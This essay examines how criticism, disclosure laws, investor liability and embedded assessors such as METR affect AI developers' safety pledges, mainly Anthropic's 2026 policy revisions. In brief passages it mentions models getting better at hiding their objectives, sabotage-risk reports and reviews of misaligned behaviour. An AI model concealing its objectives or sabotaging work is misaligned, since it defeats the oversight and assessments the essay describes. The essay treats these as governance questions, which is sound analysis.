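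The biggest gap is the lack of a register for AI safety tests. A drug trial's sponsor normally has to list it on ClinicalTrials.gov long before the results are known, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. AI developers do not routinely list their safety tests in advance. If a company ran ten tests for dangerous abilities and published seven, outsiders would have no way of knowing that three were missing. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to a register, but it covers only one company's plans.

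Merck's example and public scolding persuaded no major competitor at first, but twenty other companies had made the pledge by the end of 1993, once price controls had become a real possibility. If AI developers behave similarly, a critical story about a dropped pledge will probably have the most effect when legislators are already considering a law on the same subject. The threat of regulation varies with the promise. Some laws now require safety frameworks, but a promise to pause training is still voluntary almost everywhere.

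## How AI companies responded to criticism of revisions

Researchers had to use prices, payments and deleted web pages to infer how oil and drug companies reacted to criticism. At Anthropic, Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, has described how criticism affected him. He says that his original policy would have been "far less ambitious" if he had seen later changes as his critics do. The critics replied that a voluntary promise is worth little unless people get angry when a company breaks it. Anthropic has published four more versions of the policy since then, so readers can compare this argument with what the company did next.

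### Karnofsky's case

In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that safety policies would push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that governments could later require, and create some agreement about which risks were serious. He says getting one company to pause on its own was never a main aim. He doubted that all the promised safeguards were achievable, but he assumed companies would object to the impossible ones and that the policies would change a lot. He did not expect people to treat Anthropic's policy as a "sacred cow".

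Karnofsky thinks a rigid promise helps only if the company guessed the future correctly when making it. The promise then makes it harder to do the wrong thing under pressure, but after a wrong guess it can get in the way of doing the right thing. Anthropic's promise to protect its model weights, for example, led to a lot of work on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

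Karnofsky's most serious complaint is that the promise to pause put pressure on the people assessing risk. Under the old policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds would have needed protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that level of security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been calling for a step that could badly damage the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

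A note that Anthropic published on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, gives this account some support. The company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not yet require one. The note shows that these decisions were becoming close enough for a strong incentive to affect them. But a critic could equally say that the old thresholds were just starting to matter when Anthropic rewrote them.

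Karnofsky wants people to ask whether a change is good, without shrugging off every revision or presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he wrote, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, pointing out that he had started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year.

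Karnofsky still relies on embarrassment to make the new policy work. He argues that Anthropic's staff should work hard to meet the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. So he accepts criticism of a company for missing a goal, and objects mainly to criticism for changing one. But a company about to miss a goal can change it first, and may avoid the embarrassment unless outsiders are suspicious of such changes.

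### The objection to a "wall of shame"

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in how people judge the company. But a critic of AI companies had made a similar point earlier. In an online discussion of Lovely's 2025 article about Anthropic, one reader suggested that a watchdog group keep a "wall of shame" to deter backpedalling. The critic, apparently Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that assessed AI companies on safety, replied that this would discourage "nontrivial, falsifiable" commitments. He added that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them is usually better than one that makes none.

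The first reader then proposed a chart with a row for each thing companies should do. A cell would be black if the company had never promised to do it, orange if it had promised and green if it was doing it. On such a chart, Anthropic's cell for pausing would have turned from orange to black in February 2026. The company would have lost credit for its promise but would not have ranked below a rival that had never made one. Reporters rarely compare companies this way, because a company that continues to promise nothing has done nothing new to report.

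Stein-Perlman thought the chart was an improvement, but said almost all commitments were too vague for it to help much. He was more worried about companies that complied with weak policies while behaving dangerously than about companies that clearly broke strong ones. He preferred to judge companies on what they were doing.

### What Anthropic gained from the old promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, which he thought showed more integrity than silently breaking it later. He did not want the company to pause just because an old document said so, but he argued that a company can be right to break a promise and still have to answer for it. He wrote that anger at broken commitments "was exactly the enforcement mechanism", and that Karnofsky was treating that anger as one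 more reason not to have commitments.

Mowshowitz's case depends largely on what Anthropic had gained from its promises. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who said the company and its staff had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected the promises had also helped attract investors but could not confirm it.

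Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect itself from state-backed hackers. He also pointed to an old written exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person evidently had not read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

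Karnofsky said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. However, his colleague Drake Thomas conceded that the first version of the policy, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those at fault. He also agreed that the policy had helped with recruitment, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Thomas had little to gain from saying this, so it is better evidence than either Karnofsky's defence or Habryka's memory of private conversations.

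Anthropic may now get less credit for any new promise. Mowshowitz no longer accepts the word "committed" from the company and thinks it should say "intending". Habryka went further, arguing that Anthropic had so pointedly disowned the idea of a binding commitment that no one could accuse it of breaking the next one. In the earlier pledge calculation, less credit would lower B, the benefit the company expects from making a pledge. The company would then have less reason to make one, even if no reporter ever wrote about it.

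### Where the two sides agree

Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it, so he and Karnofsky agree that the first version promised too much. If criticism in 2026 stops another company from making a similar promise, Habryka could reasonably see that as a success, since nobody will rely on that promise when choosing a job or withdrawing support for a law.

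If AI companies promise only what they are certain to deliver, they may lose the benefits of more ambitious promises, even ones they would later drop. Karnofsky, for example, credits the old policy with stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons, although he is unsure they were worth all the effort.

Critics can also hurt the companies they would rather see win. One reader of Mowshowitz's post no longer trusted Anthropic's statements at all, but was distressed that people were punishing it more for breaking safety promises than they were punishing OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

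Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, take a position between the two. They say Anthropic had three options. It could pause when its safeguards fell short and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could withdraw the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

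But they thought Anthropic should still have made some firm promises. It could have promised minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. Such promises would be a fairly small burden and would not depend on what competitors did. They also found the loss of trust in Anthropic understandable, and said the company could rebuild it only by following its new policy.

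### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic published four amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy in the five months after the critical headlines of February 2026. If criticism makes companies promise less, Anthropic should have become more cautious about its commitments over this period. The table is based on the company's change notes and a comparison of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

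| Version | Added or tightened | Narrowed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | A clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Nothing obvious |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Nothing obvious |
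| 3.3 (26 May) | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, where before it had to be far worse | A model must be able to replace rare experts, where before it only had to help significantly |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report | The AI research threshold is harder to reach; fewer staff see complete reports; reports can be up to 30 days out of date |

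Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to get an outside review only if it had a very capable model and had heavily redacted its report. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for a review at any time, although the review may be private.

In version 3.1, one way to reach the AI research threshold was for AI progress to be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic had observed before AI was contributing much.

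Suppose the best earlier rate of progress was 10 points a year on some scale of AI ability. Without AI's help, progress would now have slowed to 6 points a year, but with it the rate is 12. This is twice 6, so it passes the test in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires twice the best earlier rate, or 20 points, so the same progress falls well short. Anthropic also now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

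Anthropic explained that the threshold should identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that AI which merely offsets a slowdown does not qualify. This reason is sensible, but crossing the threshold also makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted report and triggers the remaining promises to delay a model. These duties may begin later under the new definition. The pressure on risk assessors that Karnofsky described has probably eased, but it remains, because concluding that a model has crossed the threshold can still have unwelcome consequences.

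The change in staff access also means fewer employees can check what Anthropic removes from its public Risk Reports. The company's policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. Anthropic used to share complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. It said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grew.

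Anthropic made all of these changes openly. It recorded each amendment in the policy's changelog and published a redline for every version since May 2025 except version 3.0. That version, the biggest change, had its own blog post. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

Companies' notes on their revisions occasionally made the changes sound smaller than the policy text did. On its website, Anthropic said that version 3.1 of its policy contained two minor updates, neither of which significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, however, the company listed three changes and said that the new threshold wording involved "some substantive changes". A reporter who read only the web page would have missed this.

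The record suggests that Anthropic kept making promises after bad press, but no amendment restored the promise to pause. Most of the additions concern procedure, such as who reviews a report and what Anthropic must disclose. These promises are easier to check than the old one, which depended on a disputable judgment about whether a risk was "acceptable". An auditor can find out, for example, whether 200 employees received a report. The outside compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers only procedures.

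### Acting first and promising later

Several of Anthropic's later steps went beyond the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company committed earlier in the autumn to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and that they have since begun work. He also sets out five principles for a law on advanced AI, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He says Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hopes to "formalize" these steps over time.

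Acting before making a promise reverses the order Anthropic followed in 2023, when it promised safeguards it did not yet know how to build. A company that acts first is unlikely to face a story about a broken promise. It can also stop whenever it wants, and outsiders have no standard to hold it to until it makes a commitment. Karnofsky's experience may have encouraged this approach, but Amodei did not give fear of criticism as a reason for it.

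The pause in releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November is the most striking of these steps. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow development significantly because of a policy like the RSP. The pause covers the release of new models, not their development, so it does not prove him wrong. Amodei still calls pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

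Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company took a long pause that did it real harm. By 5 December 2026 the pause had lasted only five days, so it was too early to tell whether he was wrong.

According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei also defended Anthropic's record in October by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled by China. These examples come from the company itself. Like the November pause, they show that it will sometimes accept a commercial loss without having explicitly promised to, but not whether it would accept one large enough to threaten its position.

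### Pressing for regulation

Some critics asked Anthropic for political advocacy rather than a return to its old promise. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if one company could not solve the problem alone. Another commenter told Karnofsky that the company was partly responsible for building political support, and that Amodei should say loudly that a pause was possible and desirable.

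Anthropic became more outspoken. In June 2026, it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and promised to help create the means of doing so (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A few days later, Amodei called for mandatory tests of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In its October Roadmap, the company set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, for a policy framework on the pace of development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

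These steps match what the critics asked for, but the reason Amodei gave in June was that AI was advancing much faster than policy. Not all the critics were satisfied. When a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Other developers

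Any effect of Anthropic's bad press on its rivals should appear in the commitments they made afterwards. Williams and Freund hoped that other developers would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. When they wrote in March 2026, no other leading developer was explaining its decisions to go ahead with risky models in such a structured way.

It is unclear whether press coverage changed what the companies promised. The AI Safety Index reported a retreat from promises to pause, but this does not show whether coverage had an effect, since OpenAI's revision came before the coverage. Testing for an effect would require comparing each company's framework from just before the rewrite with its current one. xAI would be a poor test because almost all of its framework was already vague.

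OpenAI set out a different view of who should make the rules. In a June 2026 report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, it said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide them. This position is reasonable, and many of Anthropic's critics share it, but it also suits a company that would rather not make promises of its own. The statement doesn't show whether principle or convenience mattered more to OpenAI.

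A company might also publish something like a Risk Report because it has to. Williams and Freund note that the contents of Anthropic's reports broadly match what developers must already tell regulators under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. If a rival published similar information next year, it might be following the law rather than responding to Anthropic's example or the press coverage of it.

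### Studies that score companies on their promises

Scoring all companies on the same promises every year could show whether criticism changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the most careful attempt so far. The researchers took the wording of their thirty indicators directly from the commitments and searched for company documents by hand and with an AI search tool. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

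The six highest scores, all 60% or more, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. Companies that signed the commitments early also tended to score higher than later signers. The high scorers are mostly the companies that journalists watch most closely, so scrutiny may have helped. But they also have the most money and staff, and some commitments, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that mostly did not develop models.

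The study stops at the end of 2024, so it does not cover any reaction to the events of 2026. It also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have done the same work without them. The researchers recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

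The Midas Project's review of the Seoul commitments came out in February 2025 and the latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. These two and the White House study covered different questions and different groups of companies, so their results do not form a trend. Repeating the White House study would be more useful, but a company that reacted to criticism by publishing less would score lower even if its safety work had not changed. Researchers would need another source, such as an inspector inside the company, to tell whether it had reduced its safety work or only published less about it.

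### How much of this was due to coverage?

Anthropic was already considering the main change to its policy when Lovely's article about the company's backpedalling appeared in May 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February, and Thomas recalls discussions among staff in January. Bad press therefore did not start the rewrite, though the article may have affected how Anthropic wrote or announced the new version.

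Version 3.1 is the revision most clearly linked to outside comment. Anthropic said that it clarified the policy after readers pointed out ambiguous wording, though it did not say whether any of them were journalists. It also added a statement that it remained free to pause, which could have been a reply to headlines suggesting the opposite. Anthropic already had that freedom, so it gave up nothing by adding the statement.

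Other causes explain the larger changes at least as well. Anthropic's position on competition has been consistent. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported its view that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Technical difficulty clearly drove the repeated changes to the AI research threshold, which the company says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Governments were also involved in the autumn. Amodei notes that a White House agreement on superintelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, although he says Anthropic had made its own commitment voluntarily.

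The remaining evidence is Karnofsky's statement about what he would have done in 2023. It is direct evidence of how criticism can affect someone who writes these policies, but he was speaking with hindsight about a decision that many others at Anthropic also had a say in. A company that revises its promises also benefits if people believe criticism backfires, because they may then criticise it less. Stein-Perlman had no such reason to make the same argument, so it deserves to be taken seriously, but he was giving an opinion about incentives, not describing a pledge that a company had decided against.

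Anthropic's conduct after February 2026 is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that critical coverage deters companies from making specific promises. After some of the worst headlines in its history, Anthropic kept making promises that outsiders could check, and it made some of them stricter. It may be unusual, because it depends heavily on its reputation for safety and employs many people who care about the subject. Companies that had not yet published a policy when they read the headlines are the most likely to be deterred. If one of them left a specific promise out of its first policy as a result, the evidence would be in internal documents or the memories of the people involved.

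## How disclosure laws, investor liability and outside assessors change the choice

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publicly explain material changes to their safety frameworks, whether or not a reporter has noticed them. A company that sells shares to the public can also face lawsuits from investors it has misled. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine their work from the inside. All three make it harder for companies to drop a promise quietly, but some also give them new reasons to promise less.

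### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its models' catastrophic risks, how it manages them or whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

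New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely, but some of its terms are stricter. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

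The fines are tiny for companies of this size. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A company would probably worry more about the headlines from an attorney general's lawsuit than about the fine.

### Which quiet drops are still legal

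Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer legally delete a capability threshold from its framework without disclosing the change, or leave a promise in the framework and ignore it. OpenAI may have broken the law if critics were right that it released GPT-5.3-Codex without showing that it had the safeguards its framework required. Its reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous would then become a legal defence.

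The duty to give reasons also deals with a weakness in climate disclosure laws, which can require companies to publish their emissions without requiring them to explain what happened to an old target.

But SB 53 covers only frameworks for catastrophic risk. Without telling anyone, Google could still remove its promise not to build weapons, or a company could drop a pledge to label AI-generated content. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to publish a framework at all. Even a large developer can loosen its framework, release a model under the new text and publish its reasons almost a month later, and the law doesn't specify how detailed those reasons must be.

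The easiest way to comply with SB 53 is to write a vague framework from the start. The law requires a company to describe its approach but lets it choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company can comply with a framework that lists measures it "may utilize", as xAI's does, but if it promises a particular test by a particular date, it can now break the law by missing that date. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to soften such promises before publication, much as Canada's greenwashing law led oil companies to delete their climate claims.

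Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by keeping its voluntary RSP separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can make more ambitious promises in the RSP without necessarily turning each one into a legal duty. But the duty to justify material changes probably doesn't apply to the RSP either, which is a disadvantage for outsiders. The ban on misleading statements gives them some protection, since it covers what Anthropic says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

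In the earlier pledge calculation, these laws make detection almost certain for one important kind of promise. They also require large developers to publish something, though it can promise very little. If every large developer has to post justifications, open revisions may come to seem routine and attract less hostile coverage. There is little evidence for any of this yet, because in early December 2026 California's law had been in effect for only eleven months and the other two had not taken effect. Comparing companies' frameworks from before SB 53 with their current ones would help show whether specific promises have become rarer.

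### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. It amended the filing on 2 and 10 November. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This section has almost 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

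Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also said that models were getting better at hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they behaved as intended.

In the passages on reputation that reporters quoted, Anthropic mostly worried about the consequences of keeping its commitments. It said its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another warning, that the company's public positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic told investors it expected to continue its political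 advocacy anyway.

In its S-1, Anthropic was much more willing to tell investors what it had already given up for safety than what it would give up in future. In September, Amodei had proposed that AI companies slow down together and open themselves to outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would bring in assessors on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Yet in the letter at the front of the filing, the founders recall holding back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

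The press noticed both the filing's frankness and its caution. Nolan, writing for Fortune, called it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public. The Associated Press (AP) focused on the freedom Anthropic had kept. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), had a headline saying that the filing gave the company "wiggle room". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Experts told AP that the company's governance rules left it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

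### How liability affects what a company says

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a material misstatement or omission in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress later gave companies some protection for predictions that turn out to be wrong, but not for predictions made in initial public offerings.

A correction to Anthropic's filing shows how investor liability can make disclosure more accurate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph about AI speeding up the company's research. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this failure of monitoring had already happened. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as only a possibility when it has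 already occurred. The federal appeals court covering California ruled this way in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's lawyers may have spotted the problem, or the SEC's staff, who routinely comment on such filings, may have raised it.

Anthropic made a bigger change in the same paragraph. It meets the RSP's threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress if it either observes the doubling or expects it. In the 2 November version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

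Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, the company had published a safety document saying that it did not consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But someone who followed only Anthropic's safety pages could have missed the news. The company disclosed it in an amended share prospectus, a public, dated document that outsiders could compare with earlier versions but that few people read for its safety content.

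Liability also gives companies a reason to hedge their promises. Suppose Anthropic had told investors that it would pause development whenever its safeguards fell short, while its leaders privately doubted it would. Investors who lost money when it failed to pause could argue that it had misled them. They would have a much weaker case over a sentence such as "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of powerful AI, which AP quotes from Anthropic's filings. Courts often treat such aspirations as too vague for investors to rely on.

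According to The State of AI, a company that describes the dangers as bluntly as some of its own staff do gives opposing lawyers and short sellers a document to use against it. If it understates them, its own head of alignment research might contradict it publicly. Outspoken employees may therefore make a company more honest about risk, but they can't force it to make commitments.

This threat also depends on the share price, because investors can recover only losses that the misstatement caused. Jiang and her colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, on average, when companies missed their emissions targets, and BP's shares rose sharply on the day it weakened its production target. If dropping a safety pledge doesn't lower the share price either, investors will have no losses to sue over. Anthropic may be more exposed than most companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*,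 argues that the company sells trust and predictability to customers such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, so evidence that it had misled people about safety could hurt its business directly.

It is not clear that liability has made Anthropic promise less so far. The company had already moved many of its commitments into recommendations for the industry in February, eight months before it filed its S-1. Amodei had said in September that the outside assessors were the step Anthropic was taking alone. The filing mostly repeated reservations the company had already made public. A better test will be whether the next versions of its safety policy become vaguer, now that investors as well as critics can hold its statements against it.

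### Assessors inside the companies

Gadinis thinks Anthropic is strong at writing rules for itself and weaker at monitoring whether it follows them. He points out that in five decades of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did. An outside assessor working inside a company might learn of such problems much sooner.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*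 (2026), the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was redacted.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has its own agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, so it has formally kept more control over its assessors than Anthropic has over METR's team.

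That autumn, METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and a separate assessment of the pace of the company's research. Both were done on different terms.

| | Review published 20 October | Assessment published 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| What METR used | The internal Risk Report only | The private report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff interviews |
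| Anthropic's rights | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have blocked the entire October review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions. Anthropic removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more. An assessor with deeper access sees more evidence, but also more that the company will want to keep private.

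### The August risk report

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the increase at less than a factor of two, the RSP threshold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

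METR, which had both the public and private versions, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but it gave readers the impression that the threshold was further away than it was. A journalist could not have found this by comparing Anthropic's public documents, because none of them contained the relevant number.

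In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team also relied on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, so outsiders could not check how the team had settled on two. Anthropic said the redacted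 details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet it, and it based its decision on future models, so METR's publication may not have forced the admission. METR had been asking for data and interviewing staff since August, so it could have influenced Anthropic's thinking before publishing anything, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

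There is better evidence that METR's reviews lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to update the public report. In March, METR (2026) had explained that it expected a similar update after reviewing a report on the risk of sabotage. METR published its reviews of both the original and revised versions, so Anthropic could not correct a report without outsiders seeing what had been wrong with it.

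Reporters still decide how many people hear about such findings. AP (2026) covered the November assessment the day it came out, under a headline about how fast Anthropic was developing AI. METR's criticism of the August report was less dramatic but more relevant to whether readers can trust what the company publishes about its own commitments.

### Whether assessors encourage openness

An assessor inside the company could detect lapses that leave no public trace. If Anthropic shortened a round of safety tests or relaxed the security around its model weights, METR's team might hear of it from the staff involved. The team would be much more likely to detect a lapse than an outsider who can only read the company's website. In the earlier pledge calculation, that higher chance of detection alone could lead a company to make no pledge, if announcing a change remained just as damaging.

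But an assessor can also make an honest revision less damaging. In the experiments with presidents, people were more forgiving of a change of course when military experts agreed with it. An AI company that wants to drop a useless test would be more convincing if METR had examined the results and also found the test useless. METR has supported Anthropic on some points and criticised it on others, which makes its support more credible. No company has yet used an embedded assessor's findings to justify withdrawing a major promise, so it is unknown whether reporters would take much notice.

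Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) wrote in September that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. He quoted METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

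Gyges was writing before Anthropic gave up its veto and before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism suggests that those ties have not kept METR quiet, but his point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners and Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would probably attract bad press, so the arrangement still relies partly on reporters. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be harder to escape, unless Congress overrides the state's law first.
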